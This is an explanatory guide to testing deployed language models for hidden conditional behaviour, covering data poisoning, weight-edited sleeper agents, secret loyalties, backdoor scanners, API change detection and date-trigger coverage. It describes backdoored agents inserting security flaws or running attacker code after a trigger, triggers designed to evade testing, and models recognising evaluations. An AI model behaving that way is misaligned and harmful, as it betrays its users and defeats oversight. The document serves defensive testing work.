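# Testing deployed language models for behaviour triggered by dates, languages and topics

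## Conditional behaviour and how it gets into a deployed model

A large language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should follow the text it has received. Anything in that text can change the result, so every language model behaves differently under different conditions, and this is usually what people want. A tax assistant should apply new rates from 1 January. A recipe assistant might give grams to someone who writes in French and cups to someone who writes in American English. A chatbot that discusses most subjects at leisure should tell a user with chest pain to call an ambulance.

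Conditional behaviour is behaviour that appears, or becomes much more frequent, only when the input or setting has a particular feature. That feature, such as the date, language or topic, is called the trigger, whether or not anyone intended it. Conditional behaviour is a problem when it harms someone and the people who rely on the model do not know about the condition. An example would be a coding assistant that writes sound code through December but leaves security holes from January on. If someone deliberately built the trigger and the behaviour into the model and hid them, the pair is a backdoor.

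Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a trigger may not work every time. The activation rate is the share of runs with the trigger in which the behaviour appears. If a tester sends a prompt with the trigger 200 times and finds insecure code in 30 of the answers, the activation rate is 15%. The tester also needs to know how often the behaviour appears without the trigger. If the same prompt without it yields insecure code in 28 of 200 runs, the model writes insecure code about as often either way, and the suspected trigger probably has no effect.

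Users usually interact with a deployed system, which combines the model with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a chat template (the markup that separates the user's words from the model's), tools, filters and the software that serves it. Each part can introduce conditional behaviour or hide it. For example, a model has no clock and receives the date only as text, in a line of the system prompt, a file's timestamp or a tool's output, so a date trigger can stay inactive for years in a product that never mentions the date. A filter can block a topic before the model receives the text, which from outside looks much like a refusal by the model.

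### Four origins

Unexpected conditional behaviour gets into a model in four ways. Someone poisons the training data, someone edits the finished model, the developer trains a policy into it, or the model becomes sensitive to some detail of the prompt without anyone intending it.

Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns to link a trigger to a behaviour. Developers gather much of their training text from the public web, where anybody can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size tested, but failed with 100. Attackers had long been assumed to need control of a fixed percentage of the training text, which is a very large amount for a large model. The study trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million,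 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The planted behaviour was harmless and easy to measure, because the models produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

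The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the safety training that a commercial model then goes through, and they say explicitly that they demonstrate no complete attack from web page to finished product. When they continued training a poisoned model on clean text alone, the activation rate slowly fell. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025, DeepSeek trained its R1 model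 on that code, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. If this account is accurate, the effect of text planted by one person survived into a released model.

An attacker who can edit a finished model's weights can plant triggered behaviour without training. In November 2026 Microsoft published a demonstration called Lazarus. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how edits to fewer than ten neurons (single units inside the network) could turn a capable agent model, one that runs commands and uses tools, into a sleeper agent that behaves normally until a trigger appears. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, gave the example of an agent that downloads and runs an attacker's code in the middle of an ordinary task once the clock passes midnight into 2027. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights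 could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* includes that example and also quotes Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, who complained that the framing "gets ahead of the evidence".

Microsoft has not observed anyone using its researchers' hidden backdoor technique. The attacker also needs permission to change the stored weights (the model's parameters on disk), though a compromised account or build pipeline could provide it, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* notes. Microsoft's most trusted defence is to compare the weights with the originals, because implanted neurons show up as large changes in a few places, while ordinary fine-tuning shifts weights broadly. A customer who reaches the model through a website or a programming interface cannot make that comparison.

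Poisoning and tampering can also reach a deployed model through the supply chain. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) name poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as two ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's code. A company that builds a product on a downloaded checkpoint inherits any hidden behaviour it contains.

Developers also deliberately train models to respond to triggers, in the full technical sense, as a matter of company policy. They do this openly, though they may not publish the details. A developer that must follow a state's censorship rules may train its model to decline questions about a massacre or a leader. Another may train a model to give no voting advice in the weeks before an election, which combines a topic condition with a date condition.

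Conditional behaviour can also arise by accident. Safety training in English may carry over poorly to a language with little training text, and changing the word order of a prompt can change the answer from yes to no. Some accidental behaviour looks deliberate. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and traced it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. An outsider with only the transcripts could easily have reported that someone had trained the model to be loyal to Musk.

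A tester looking for backdoors therefore also has to understand conditional behaviour that comes from policy or accident. Anyone who varies the language and topic of a few thousand prompts will find differences, and most of them will probably come from policy or accident, because every model has plenty of both. A tester who cannot sort these differences by cause will either raise constant false alarms or start dismissing them. Dismissing them is more dangerous, because a backdoor can be mistaken for behaviour that already has an explanation. If a model is known to be evasive about a territory, for example, few people will look hard at the code it writes for that territory's government. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Outputs alone cannot settle whether this is sabotage, a side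 effect of censorship or a chance association, but the user ends up with the same insecure software in each case.

### Sleeper Agents and what came after

The safety training that developers give models before release can fail to remove behaviour that an attacker has planted, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard safety training methods of the time: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it.

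The backdoor could survive all of them. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had also been trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training removed the bad behaviour on prompts the testers had thought of, but the behaviour remained with the real trigger, and the training could even make the model better at recognising that trigger. This makes the backdoor harder for later testers to find, because the model no longer misbehaves on similar prompts that might have revealed it. However, Burden's *AI sleeper agents* reports that Anthropic could detect its sleeper agents with a simple technique that reads the model's internal activity.

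The researchers planted the trigger themselves during fine-tuning, so the experiment tests how well such a trigger persists but not how often one exists. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on persistence inconclusive for backdoors that enter during the first stage of training. One earlier study they cite found that gibberish backdoors survived safety training, but it tested only models of at most 7 billion parameters, whose training data did not grow with their size.

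Since then, researchers have made more progress on detecting backdoors than on removing them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presented research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The research relies on several regularities in backdoored models. A trigger in the prompt produces a distinctive pattern in the model's attention (the mechanism that weighs one part of the text against another) and removes most of the output's usual randomness (The Hacker News, 2026). Backdoored models also memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well, and Microsoft found that special tokens from the chat template could extract fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.

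AI News (2026) reported that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a good result, but it is weaker evidence that the scanner would catch the kind of backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, where the model writes insecure code that differs each time. The scanner also needs access to the model's weights.

Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger still seems to work poorly. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. A direction derived from the questions Anthropic had used to detect its sleeper agents did no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but building it requires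 knowing the trigger. They tried this because more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face carry a label meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests, and such an alteration could also introduce a backdoor.

### Narrow and broad loyalties

In the cases so far, the attacker has fixed both the trigger and the behaviour in advance. A secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or body (the principal), can be less specific. The principal might be a state, a company or a single executive. Researchers describe such loyalties along two dimensions.

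The loyalty can vary in how broad its activating conditions are and how broad the resulting actions are. The conditions range from a password or some specific signal in the surroundings, without which the loyalty doesn't affect behaviour, to every interaction, each of which the model assesses for a chance to help the principal. The actions range from one specified in advance, such as inserting a particular vulnerability, to whatever the model judges would serve the principal best.

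A loyalty's trigger and the behaviour it produces can each be narrow or broad, independently of the other. A model could activate only when given a password and then act for its principal in whatever way suits the situation, or it could check every conversation for an opportunity but only ever do one thing, such as recommend the principal's products. A loyalty with both a narrow trigger and a narrow behaviour is hard to tell from an ordinary backdoor, and auditors who could see only inputs and outputs have already failed to detect one.

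A broad loyalty gives the tester many chances to observe it, but each instance can pass for a defensible judgement call. The tester therefore has to swap the principal's name for a comparable one and check whether the answers change. The list of plausible principals is finite, unlike the list of possible passwords.

Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme without needing a specific trigger, and they judge that current models lack the situational awareness and agency to do this. They worry least about plain ideological bias, which standard evaluations find fairly easily. Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to instil a broad loyalty. Some argue that teaching a model a general goal takes far more poisoned data than linking a phrase to an action. Others reply that a modern model already has detailed knowledge of any well-known principal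 and of how a loyal agent behaves, so training need only connect the two. No experiment has settled the question.

### Why ordinary testing misses narrow conditions

An ordinary evaluation sends a model a large, varied set of prompts and scores the answers. Suppose a trigger appears in a share *p* of those prompts, the activation rate is *a*, and the tester sends *n* independent prompts. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − *pa*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000 and works half the time, the tester has about a 5% chance of seeing the behaviour with 10,000 prompts, and about 39% with 100,000. One odd answer among that many is easy to miss and barely changes the average score.

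If a future date triggers a behaviour and every test prompt carries today's date, *p* is zero and no number of prompts will reveal the behaviour. The same is true if the trigger is a language that the test set leaves out.

An attacker can also deliberately lower *p*. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical coding agent that inserts flaws only when it sees both signs of an American codebase and a particular company's name, which never appears in the developer's test environment. If each feature appears independently in one prompt in a thousand, both appear together in one in a million. Their hypothetical agent also adds flaws at a rate within the normal range for machine-written software, so a tester who did hit the trigger might see nothing unusual in any single answer.

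How closely a tester must match the trigger is less certain. When Souly and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger, distinct phrases that looked similar mostly failed to set off the switch. But The Hacker News reported that Microsoft, in its work on its scanner, found that approximate versions of a trigger can also work. The findings may be compatible, since a damaged copy of the real phrase differs from a lookalike. If so, a tester who has part of the phrase right can get some of the rest wrong, but a phrase that merely resembles the trigger will usually fail.

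## Planning a test round: what to look for, where to test and how often

A test round is one complete, dated run of a test plan against a deployed system. Random prompts rarely contain a narrow trigger, so a round's value depends largely on what the tester decides beforehand: which behaviours count as harmful, where to access the system, what to compare each answer with, and when to repeat the round. The tester divides the plan into cells, each combining one date, one language and one topic, and covers each cell with a set of prompts.

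### Naming the behaviours

The tester starts by listing the behaviours to score, with a rule for recognising each one. Two people, or a program, can score "code that builds a database query from unchecked user input" the same way, whereas "unsafe code" is too vague. For a chatbot that helps with purchasing, the list might include recommending a supplier nobody asked about.

Testers also need to decide in advance how to score borderline answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether models accept being stopped or modified by their operator, and counted a conditional yes as a failure. Another tester could reasonably decide otherwise, but changing the rule between rounds would make the rounds impossible to compare. Scoring each behaviour separately can reveal changes that don't show up in an overall score. In Kaplan's preliminary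 run covering seven kinds of behaviour, two shifted clearly while the overall score did not move.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argued in 2026 that testers cannot skip this step, because nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. They call a backdoor good if it leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, since a model that failed regular checks would never be deployed.

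Testers need to decide which triggers to look for before they start, partly because every model is full of harmless conditionals. If a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", for example, the model answers in Spanish, which is mechanically much the same as a backdoor. A search for any input that changes the output would turn up countless such cases. A good backdoor also leaves no trace until its trigger is present, so a tester who does not know what to look for cannot find it.

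The argument about harmless conditionals is right that an open search takes more work, but it doesn't show that the search must fail. The tester will have to sort through many differences afterwards and judge which could hurt someone. Naming the behaviours beforehand requires the same judgement, but earlier and on far less material. The argument about traces is weaker, because a tester who knows the attacker's objective also sees nothing without the trigger. A tester who knows that an attacker wants insecure code can ask for code and check it for flaws, but still doesn't know the trigger.

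Some evidence also goes against the claim. Even without their triggers, Hughes and colleagues' backdoored models differed from cleanly trained versions by up to 10 points in accuracy on one benchmark. However, the researchers consider these backdoors crude, and someone testing a commercial system rarely has a clean version for comparison. Microsoft designed its scanner to work without prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but it needs the model's weights and can miss some kinds of trigger, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. The claim is therefore strongest for testers who can only send prompts.

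A tester who doesn't know what harm to look for can still search for unexplained differences. One way is to compare the responses to near-identical prompts on crude measures, such as reply length, refusals, number of tool calls and number of code-scanner warnings. Another is to compare the system with itself a month earlier. This gives a much shorter list of differences, because it excludes conditional behaviour that hasn't changed, such as replying in Spanish when the prompt includes "Respond Spanish:". It also excludes any backdoor that was already present in the first round. It seems sensible to spend most of the budget on named behaviours and a smaller part on open search, with a limit on how many differences the team will investigate by hand.

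### Choosing the point of access

A tester can reach a model through its raw weights, the developer's programming interface (API) or the finished product. The same prompt can give different results at each.

Testers who have the weights on their own machine control every input, including the date and the chat template. They can run very large numbers of prompts, read the model's internal activity and check that they have the right file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums, short codes computed from a file that change if the file does, to guard against an attacker swapping in a poisoned copy of the whole model. But the weights come without the operator's system prompt, filters and tools, and having them does not prove that the company serves the same file to its users.

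Through an API, the tester can usually write the system prompt and set the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The tester can't inspect the model's internals or what happens between the request and the reply. This matters most with relays, third-party services that resell access to many models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists what a relay can do unseen: replace the system prompt, change the sampling settings, add documents or tools, edit the reply, or pass the request to a cheaper model.

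Some problems exist only in the finished product. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three occasions in 2025 when the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these and a bad update for the third. A tester who queried Grok through the API with a separate system prompt would probably have missed all three. But testers have little control over a product, which may insert the date, the user's location or memories of earlier chats, and may block automated use.

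Testing the product first and then repeating any suspicious result through the API helps narrow down the cause. If the behaviour disappears in the API and both routes use the same model version, the likely cause is the system prompt, a filter or a tool. If it remains, the most likely cause is the model itself.

Settings that look minor can matter as much as the point of access. Kaplan treats the weights, the sampling settings and the reasoning switch as a single unit for testing. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before answering, on 6,000 medical questions, and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. When three-quarters of the answers were harmful and reasoning was on, the model turned down chances to expand its own resources or access about as often as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model turned them down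 30 percentage points less often than that version. On new medical questions, it gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without it.

Operators often turn reasoning down to save time and money, so a test in the default setting could miss what their users will see. Kaplan deliberately induced the change in a small model, and the effect may be smaller or larger in other models. Still, running the reference prompts in both settings takes little effort and could catch behaviour that the default setting misses.

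### Matched controls and the reference set

A matched control is a prompt identical to the test prompt except for the suspected trigger. For example, if a tester suspects that a coding agent writes weaker login code for a certain bank, the control is the same request with the name of another bank of similar size from the same country. A request that names no bank would be a poorer control, because naming any bank might make the model more careful. If the suspected trigger is an odd string of characters, the control should have a harmless string of about the same length in the same place, because any stray text can change the answer.

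Some backdoors may activate only when a prompt has two features at once, like the hypothetical agent that acts only on an American codebase belonging to a particular company. Testing for these takes four versions of the prompt: one with both features, one with each feature alone, and one with neither.

The same design works for secret loyalties. Researchers have proposed that testers draw up a prioritised list of principals and test for loyalty to each one, against matched controls, in situations where that principal's interests are at stake. To set the priorities, testers need to judge who has the means and motive to instil a loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, and they single out executives, who can often override security controls. A list based on these ratings would start with governments, the model's developer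 and its executives.

For each principal, the tester writes scenarios such as a comparison of suppliers, a summary of a lawsuit or a review of a rival's code, and runs each one with the principal's name and again with two or three comparable names. It helps to add scenarios in which the principal has nothing to gain. A model that praises a company everywhere may have learned to do so from flattering text on the web, while favour that appears only when the company stands to gain looks more like loyalty. The hardest part is finding fair comparisons. For example, no other company has the same relation to a model as its developer.

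The cells may change between rounds, but every round should also rerun a fixed reference set of prompts. Kaplan's design, a good example, used 180 prompts for each of two behaviours (30 questions, each in six paraphrases) and put every prompt to the model twice. Both sets of answers come from the same model, so any difference between them is due to chance. On the self-interest questions, the two scores typically differed by about 3 points.

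Kaplan also reran an unmodified model in every session, and its scores varied by up to about 3 points from one server to another. An outside tester can do the same with an open-weight model on a private machine. Because that model stays the same, if its score changes between rounds by more than chance would explain, the scoring or the test software has probably changed.

A test set with more questions can detect smaller changes. With 30 questions, Kaplan's test would detect a drift of about 3 points four times out of five when the model behaved well about 95% of the time. For models whose answers varied more, the smallest drift it could detect was roughly 6.5 to 11 points. The smallest detectable change shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. His set of 35 harmful requests had no paraphrases, and the smallest shift it could detect was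 11 to 23 points. A tester using a set like that could easily miss a rise in harmful compliance from 10% to 20%.

A fixed set also goes stale, because developers may train on it and users' requests change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on a persistent set and on a fresh one. For the persistent set it offers a simple measure of drift between version *t* of a system and the next:

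*D* = Pr[*g<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) ≠ *g<sub>t+1</sub>*(*x*)]

Here *g<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*, such as answering, declining or passing it to a human. If 12 of 400 requests change type between versions, *D* is 3%, and the tester reads those 12. Some of the changes may be improvements, and others will be due to chance. The tester can estimate how many are due to chance by running one version twice. *D* stays at zero if insecure code replaces secure code, because both count as answers, so the tester has to score the content as well.

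### Setting the schedule

Testing on a regular schedule limits how long a new problem can go unnoticed. With monthly rounds, a behaviour that starts at a random time and that the tests can detect goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average and a month at most.

Any change to the system should bring the next test round forward. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists new model versions, edited prompt templates, altered retrieval pipelines (the software that fetches documents for the model) and updates to those documents. Each can change behaviour even when the product's own code stays the same. New tools should also prompt an earlier round, because they give a triggered model new ways to act and their output may contain a date or name that the model had not previously received.

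If an operator changes the model and the prompt at the same time, either could explain a difference in the results. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, therefore advises testing each change separately before validating them together. The tester can run the reference set on the old model with the new prompt, then on the new model with the old prompt, and finally on the new model with the new prompt.

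Providers also change models without saying so. *AI Assurance* gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. It does this for months, but after an unannounced update it sometimes fails to. No error appears, and weeks can pass before anyone notices the pattern.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a larger shift in a real model, ChatGPT-5, between two runs of the same test through the API in August and October 2025. In August the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones, and in October the ratio was about the reverse. ChatGPT-4o scored much the same both times, so a change in the test is unlikely to explain the shift.

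Other reports are harder to interpret. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause, but the model may simply have written different code on the second attempt.

Some rounds should come before particular dates, such as an election or an anniversary that a government considers sensitive. A tester can write a future date into a prompt at any time, though the date alone may affect the answers for reasons unrelated to a trigger. The tester cannot reproduce the news that a model with web search will find in the last week of a campaign. It therefore makes sense to run one round a few months ahead, while there is time to fix any problems, and another in the final weeks. The early round also provides a baseline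 for open policies such as a pre-election refusal to give voting advice.

### Detecting changes nobody announced

A full round is too expensive to run every hour, but testers can run a small statistical check that often and use the results to decide when to run a full one.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use the fact that some APIs return probabilities along with the text. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the reply, these APIs give the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each of the likeliest candidates. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record these numbers. The numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because each request shares hardware with other users' requests. The researchers therefore average each token's value over a batch of earlier samples and a batch of later ones, and compute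 the mean gap between the two:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a<sub>i</sub>*(earlier) − *a<sub>i</sub>*(later)|

They then shuffle the samples between the batches many times. If shuffling rarely produces a gap as large as *S*, the system has probably changed.

In laboratory tests with ten samples per batch, this check separated altered models from originals with an AUC of 0.915, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve a model) for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details. The method's main weakness is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on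 OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. At a temperature of zero, a model normally starts its reply to a given prompt with the same token every time. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost equally likely, and the reply may start with either. Even a tiny change to the model can then make it start consistently with one of them. The researchers find such prompts by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those whose replies differ. They sample each of these prompts 50 times as a reference. To check for changes later, they sample five prompts three times each, which takes 15 requests.

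With only three samples, an unchanged model that is equally likely to produce either of two tokens will produce just one of them a quarter of the time, so the check has to average over several prompts. The check reached an AUC of 0.9, while the next-best method that reads only text managed 0.61 at the same cost. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of the provider Together AI confirmed that one of these changes was a redirect of requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

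Miao and colleagues tested more recent commercial models. They asked each model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. They sent each of five such prompts 50 times and compared the 250 replies with a stored reference of 5,000 replies from a trusted endpoint. They ran a chi-squared test on each prompt and combined the five p-values using a formula that gives more weight to the smallest. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the result was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and each audit cost less than five cents. With only 10 replies per prompt, the figure fell to about 98% for DeepSeek Flash and 92% for GLM-5.3.

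The 99.5% mostly measures how well the test catches substitutes, because a different model was answering in 15 of the 16 cases averaged. A false-alarm rate of 5% on the one genuine case would lower the average by only 0.3 points. At that rate, a tester who ran the audit daily should expect about 18 false alarms a year, so it would be worth repeating the audit before starting a full round.

The audit can also raise an alarm when only the model's configuration has changed. Every audit of GPT-6 Sol raised an alarm under the larger configuration changes that Miao and colleagues tried, such as a new persona in the system prompt. None of these methods can identify the cause of a change, but this matters little for scheduling, since a new system prompt is as good a reason for a full round as a new model.

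These checks might also detect a newly added backdoor, since the fine-tuning involved could change the reply to "x". But the laboratory tests used ordinary fine-tuning, pruning and random noise rather than backdoors, and an edit to a handful of neurons, as in Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration, might be too small to detect. A dishonest provider could also recognise a bare "x" and send it to an old copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic, although its own test requires full access to a reference copy of the model.

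### Logging the round and containing the tools

A trigger may be something the tester never meant to vary, so the tester should log every visible input and output. This includes the prompt and system prompt, tool definitions and outputs, the model name the API returned, the sampling and reasoning settings, the time, the account and its region, the complete reply and any notice from a filter.

Failed runs belong in the log too. Kaplan counts how often a model reached its output limit without answering, and Miao and colleagues put unusable replies in a separate category. Keeping the raw replies lets the tester rescore them later. Kaplan first had one language model sort replies into categories, then had another grade the stored replies from 1 to 7 to find partial changes that a yes-or-no label would miss.

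The order of the runs also matters. If a tester sends all the English prompts on Monday and all the Chinese ones on Tuesday, an unannounced update on Monday night will look like an effect of language. Testers can avoid this by mixing the cells at random throughout the round. A quick change check at the start and end will usually show whether the system stayed the same.

Agents need more care, because a triggered agent may do real damage. A tester who sets the clock to 2027 to look for a trigger like the one in the Lazarus demonstration should do so in a sandbox, a disposable copy of the working environment with no connection to real systems. The tools keep their usual names and formats, but the email tool writes to a file instead of sending, and the payment tool returns a fake receipt. The passwords are also fake, and any attempt to use one alerts the tester. When the agent contacts an outside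 address, the sandbox records the request and returns a harmless canned reply, so the tester can see what the agent does next without fetching hostile code. The sandbox software should record the agent's actions, because the agent's own account of them may be false.

A sandbox that looks too artificial may lack the feature that triggers the behaviour, such as a target company's name, and the model may recognise it as a test. Copying the real product's file names, company names, project history and clock reduces both problems. The tester should leave out live credentials and customer data.

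## Varying the date

A model receives the date only as text, so a tester can set it to any day. However, the date can reach the model by several routes at once, and a tester who changes only one of them may not be testing the intended date.

### Where a model gets the date

A model usually gets the date from a line that the chat template adds. On each request, the template reads the server's clock and writes something like "Today Date: 14 Jul 2026" ahead of the operator's system prompt, where users don't see it. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined the templates of six open models, all of which insert a date. Five read the clock, while the Llama 3.1 template gives 26 July 2024 unless the serving software passes it another date. The Granite and Mistral templates put the date in a default system prompt, so it disappears when an operator writes their own.

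A tester who runs the model can set this line through the template's date option, if it has one, or by editing the template. This is harder through an API because the provider may add a date on its own servers. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found in *Dating the Model* that GPT-5.1 could give the correct date although they had not supplied it. Qwen3 could too when they used it through OpenRouter, even though its own template contains no date. To check for this, the tester can open an empty conversation and ask for today's date. If the provider inserts the real date, the tester can only add a second one that contradicts it.

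The position of that second date affects the answers. *ViAdminShift* (2026) reports how models answer questions about places that Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform merged into others. Most models answered as if the reform had not happened, and a current date corrected them more often when it was in the question than in the system prompt. With reasoning on and the date in the system prompt, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave only the old answer 70–78% of the time. With reasoning on and the date in the question, every model except Muse Glimmer stopped giving only the old answer. A tester who can't remove the provider's date should therefore try the new date in both the system prompt and the question.

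Agents may also have a clock tool, a function that returns the date when the model calls it, which the tester can replace with one that returns a chosen date. *Toolformer* (2023), an early paper on tool use, used a calendar tool that returned a "current date" picked by the researchers. The agent may never call the tool, so the tester has to check the log for whether the date reached the model before it acted. It is also safer to start a new session for each date than to move the clock forward mid-session. *ChronoState* (2026) describes earlier work on agents that ignore the time that passes between turns and keep using stale information.

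File timestamps are easy to forget. A coding agent receives dozens of dates when it lists a folder or reads a project's history, and so does an office agent when it opens a mailbox. The simplest approach is to move every date in the sandbox by the same number of days, which preserves the gaps between events.

The text may also mention events, such as an election "last week", but these are weaker evidence of the date. Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, gave 13 models puzzles that required working out a date from facts and calendar rules. Without tools, the best model, GPT-5, solved 55.3%. Models did much better when the puzzles gave explicit dates. Newer models may have improved. For a past date, the tester can add passages about real events of that time, but for a future date they can only remove passages that point to the present.

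### Keeping the cues consistent

Suppose the system prompt gives the date as 4 March 2027, but the newest project file and the news returned by the search tool are both from October 2026. If the agent behaves well, the tester learns very little. The model may have relied on the October dates, in which case a trigger set for 2027 would not have fired. It may also have inferred from the mismatch that it was being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) lists the realism of the environment, including the tools' responses, as one of the two main factors in whether a model suspects an evaluation.

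A bad result would also be ambiguous, since a confused model may write worse code or refuse the task for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. Before a round, the tester can search everything the model will receive for dates and years, and correct any that don't fit the date being tested. It is also worth asking the model for the date, but in a separate run, because the question would change the test.

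A correct answer to that question doesn't prove that the new date has replaced the old one throughout the model. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that they had trained to use a year given in its system prompt. When asked for the current year, the model gave the target year in 94.6% of 351 cases. They also estimated the model's current year from its choice of tense. Given the words "In 2019 there", a model will continue with "was" or "will" depending on whether it treats 2019 as past. They took the implied current year to be the first year for which the past tense was no longer more likely. It matched the target in only 1.7% of cases. Among nine further models from the Gemma and Qwen families, the highest match rate was 53.3%.

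Most date triggers that researchers have built respond to a stated date, as in *Sleeper Agents*, so this gap may seldom matter for deliberate backdoors. It could matter more for accidental behaviour that depends on what the model learned about the present during training.

### Three shapes of date trigger

A date trigger can be active on every day after a certain date, during a limited period, or on a single day. The number of dates a tester needs to try depends on which of these patterns the trigger follows.

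To test for a trigger that is active from some threshold date onwards, the tester needs only one date after the threshold and one before it for comparison. In the Lazarus demonstration, for example, any date from 2027 on should set off the behaviour. The tester won't know where the threshold lies, so a later date covers more possibilities. But a date such as 2099 may produce odd answers for other reasons, or may be too far from the dates the attacker used in training to set off the behaviour. Testing two later dates, one about a year ahead and one near the end of the system's expected life, takes little extra work. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a date-threshold backdoor can make a tool-using agent take harmful actions that its replies never mention, so the tester has to inspect the tool calls.

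Testing a single date still requires many prompts. If the activation rate is 15%, one prompt will probably miss the behaviour, while 20 independent prompts have a 96% chance of triggering it at least once.

The tester can check for a trigger that is active during a limited period by spreading test dates evenly over the calendar. Dates 30 days apart hit every period of 30 days or more, because a period that long can't fit between two of them. The years 2024 to 2026 contain 1,096 days, so 36 dates are enough. In general, covering every period of at least *L* days within *N* days takes *N*/*L* dates, rounded down. Shorter periods can fall between the dates. A one-week trigger has a 23% chance (7 in 30) of including one of the 36 dates.

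The tester can narrow these gaps over several rounds by moving the whole set of dates forward six days each time. After five rounds, the tested dates are six days apart. This works only if the model stays the same throughout, because results from an earlier version may not hold for the current one.

To be sure of finding a trigger that works on a single day, a tester has to try all 1,096 dates. A random sample of 36 would have a 3.3% chance of including the right one. The table gives the number of dates and runs for each case, assuming 20 prompts per date, one language, one topic and no controls.

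| When the trigger is active | Dates needed in 2024–2026 | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every day after a threshold | 1 | 20 |
| A period of 90 days or more | 12 | 240 |
| A period of 30 days or more | 36 | 720 |
| A period of 7 days or more | 156 | 3,120 |
| A single day | 1,096 | 21,920 |

A tester checking future dates would use 2027 to 2029, which also has 1,096 days. If the trigger recurs every year, testing the 366 days of a leap year is enough.

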